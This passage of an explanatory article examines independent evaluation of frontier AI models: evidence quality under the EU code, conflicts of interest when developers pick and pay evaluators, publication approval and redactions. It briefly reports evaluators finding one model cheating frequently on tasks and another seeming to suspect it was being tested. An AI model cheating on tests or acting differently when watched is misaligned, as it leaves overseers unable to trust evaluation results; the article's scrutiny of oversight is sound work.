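The budget and elicitation lines also help with later comparisons. If another evaluator reports that Model D scored 58% on the same tasks, with 20 million tokens and a different harness, the five-point difference isn't evidence that Model D is better.

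### The EU code's three requirements

Unlike both lists, the EU's code of practice sets requirements for the quality of the evidence. The Network cites three from Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A report can include every item on both lists and still not meet these requirements.

*Internal validity* means that the result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure, without distortion from faults in the setup. In Model C's report, the lines on elicitation, cheating and task checks provide most of the evidence for it. If the hidden tests had rejected ten of the 30 second fixes, the score would be a poor measure of the model's ability even if the report disclosed the rejections.

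For *external validity*, the line on content is the most useful, because a company can see from it that all 120 bugs come from Python projects. If the company's engineers mostly maintain old banking software in another language, the score is of little use to them.

Reproducing an evaluation requires the logs, settings, code and the same model. An evaluator that tested an unreleased checkpoint can't supply the model, so the developer would have to keep that checkpoint and let somebody else test it. Evaluators should also request this access at the start.

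The code also calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is more specific about what to report, such as which safety measures were active.

### Developers that choose their own examiners

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, grant the access, often pay for the work, and publish guidance on how to do it. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill may avoid upsetting that developer, even if nobody asks the evaluator to change a finding. Critics compare this arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

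Business ties add to the problem. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, reportedly turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI. Goodfire's assessment work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles consulting more than an independent check.

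Pressure on employees can also affect what evaluators learn. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff members who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious when answering evaluators' questions.

Control over publication may be the most serious concern. Sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 require evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing research. Under these terms, the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work with those models, and the terms of the agreement are also confidential. An evaluator bound by them probably couldn't reveal that OpenAI had blocked a finding. Apollo's 2026 terms are better because they allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect its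 conclusions.

Developers have several replies:

- **Payment.** OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to give a good result, but an evaluator may still want to be invited back.
- **Independence rules.** Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's new protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.
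- **Lack of alternatives.** The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, points out that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Excluding everyone who has worked with a developer would leave very few.
- **Unfavourable results.** METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating, and Apollo reported that GPT-5.5 often seemed to suspect a test, which weakened a reassuring result. These findings show that evaluators can publish bad news about a developer that gives them access, but readers can't know how many others never appeared.

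The content of OpenAI's guidance is also some evidence against the objection. The playbook recommends stronger harnesses and larger budgets, which usually make a model look more capable and therefore more dangerous. Its warning about excessive attack budgets favours the company, and its recommendation of a baseline in Codex could too, but most of its advice makes a falsely reassuring result less likely.

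These replies justify using the evaluations, but they don't make the evaluators independent. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But regulators place those examiners. Anthropic chose METR itself, and no law requires the company to host evaluators. Until an outside body appoints and funds evaluators, their most valuable protection is the right to publish without the developer's approval. METR has that right at Anthropic, subject to redactions, and other evaluators should ask for it.

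### What can stay secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, since details of a working jailbreak could help attackers and training details could help competitors. But information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and CNA reports that this has led to disputes over redactions.

Evaluators can at least say what kind of evidence they are withholding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on such evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust. METR also says it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

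Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a stricter rule for conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it.

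Developers also want time to respond. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. There is much less reason to delay a capability score, because the developer has nothing to fix and a long delay could keep the score from the public until after the release. The agreement should set a deadline after which the evaluator can publish even if the flaw remains.

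Evaluators also need to keep their test items private, because the items lose much of their value once they are public. The developer may see the tasks when an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers. OpenAI says that where evaluators needed it, it has offered not to keep the prompts and answers (zero data retention). Publishing complete logs would still reveal the tasks and often their solutions. The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs but doesn't require publication, and OpenAI makes its reporting list subject to security and confidentiality.

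In the software-repair test, the evaluator could publish five tasks that it no longer plans to use, with all their transcripts, and describe the other 115 in general terms. A second evaluator could then inspect the remaining logs under a confidentiality agreement and check the decision to disqualify the 18 trials.
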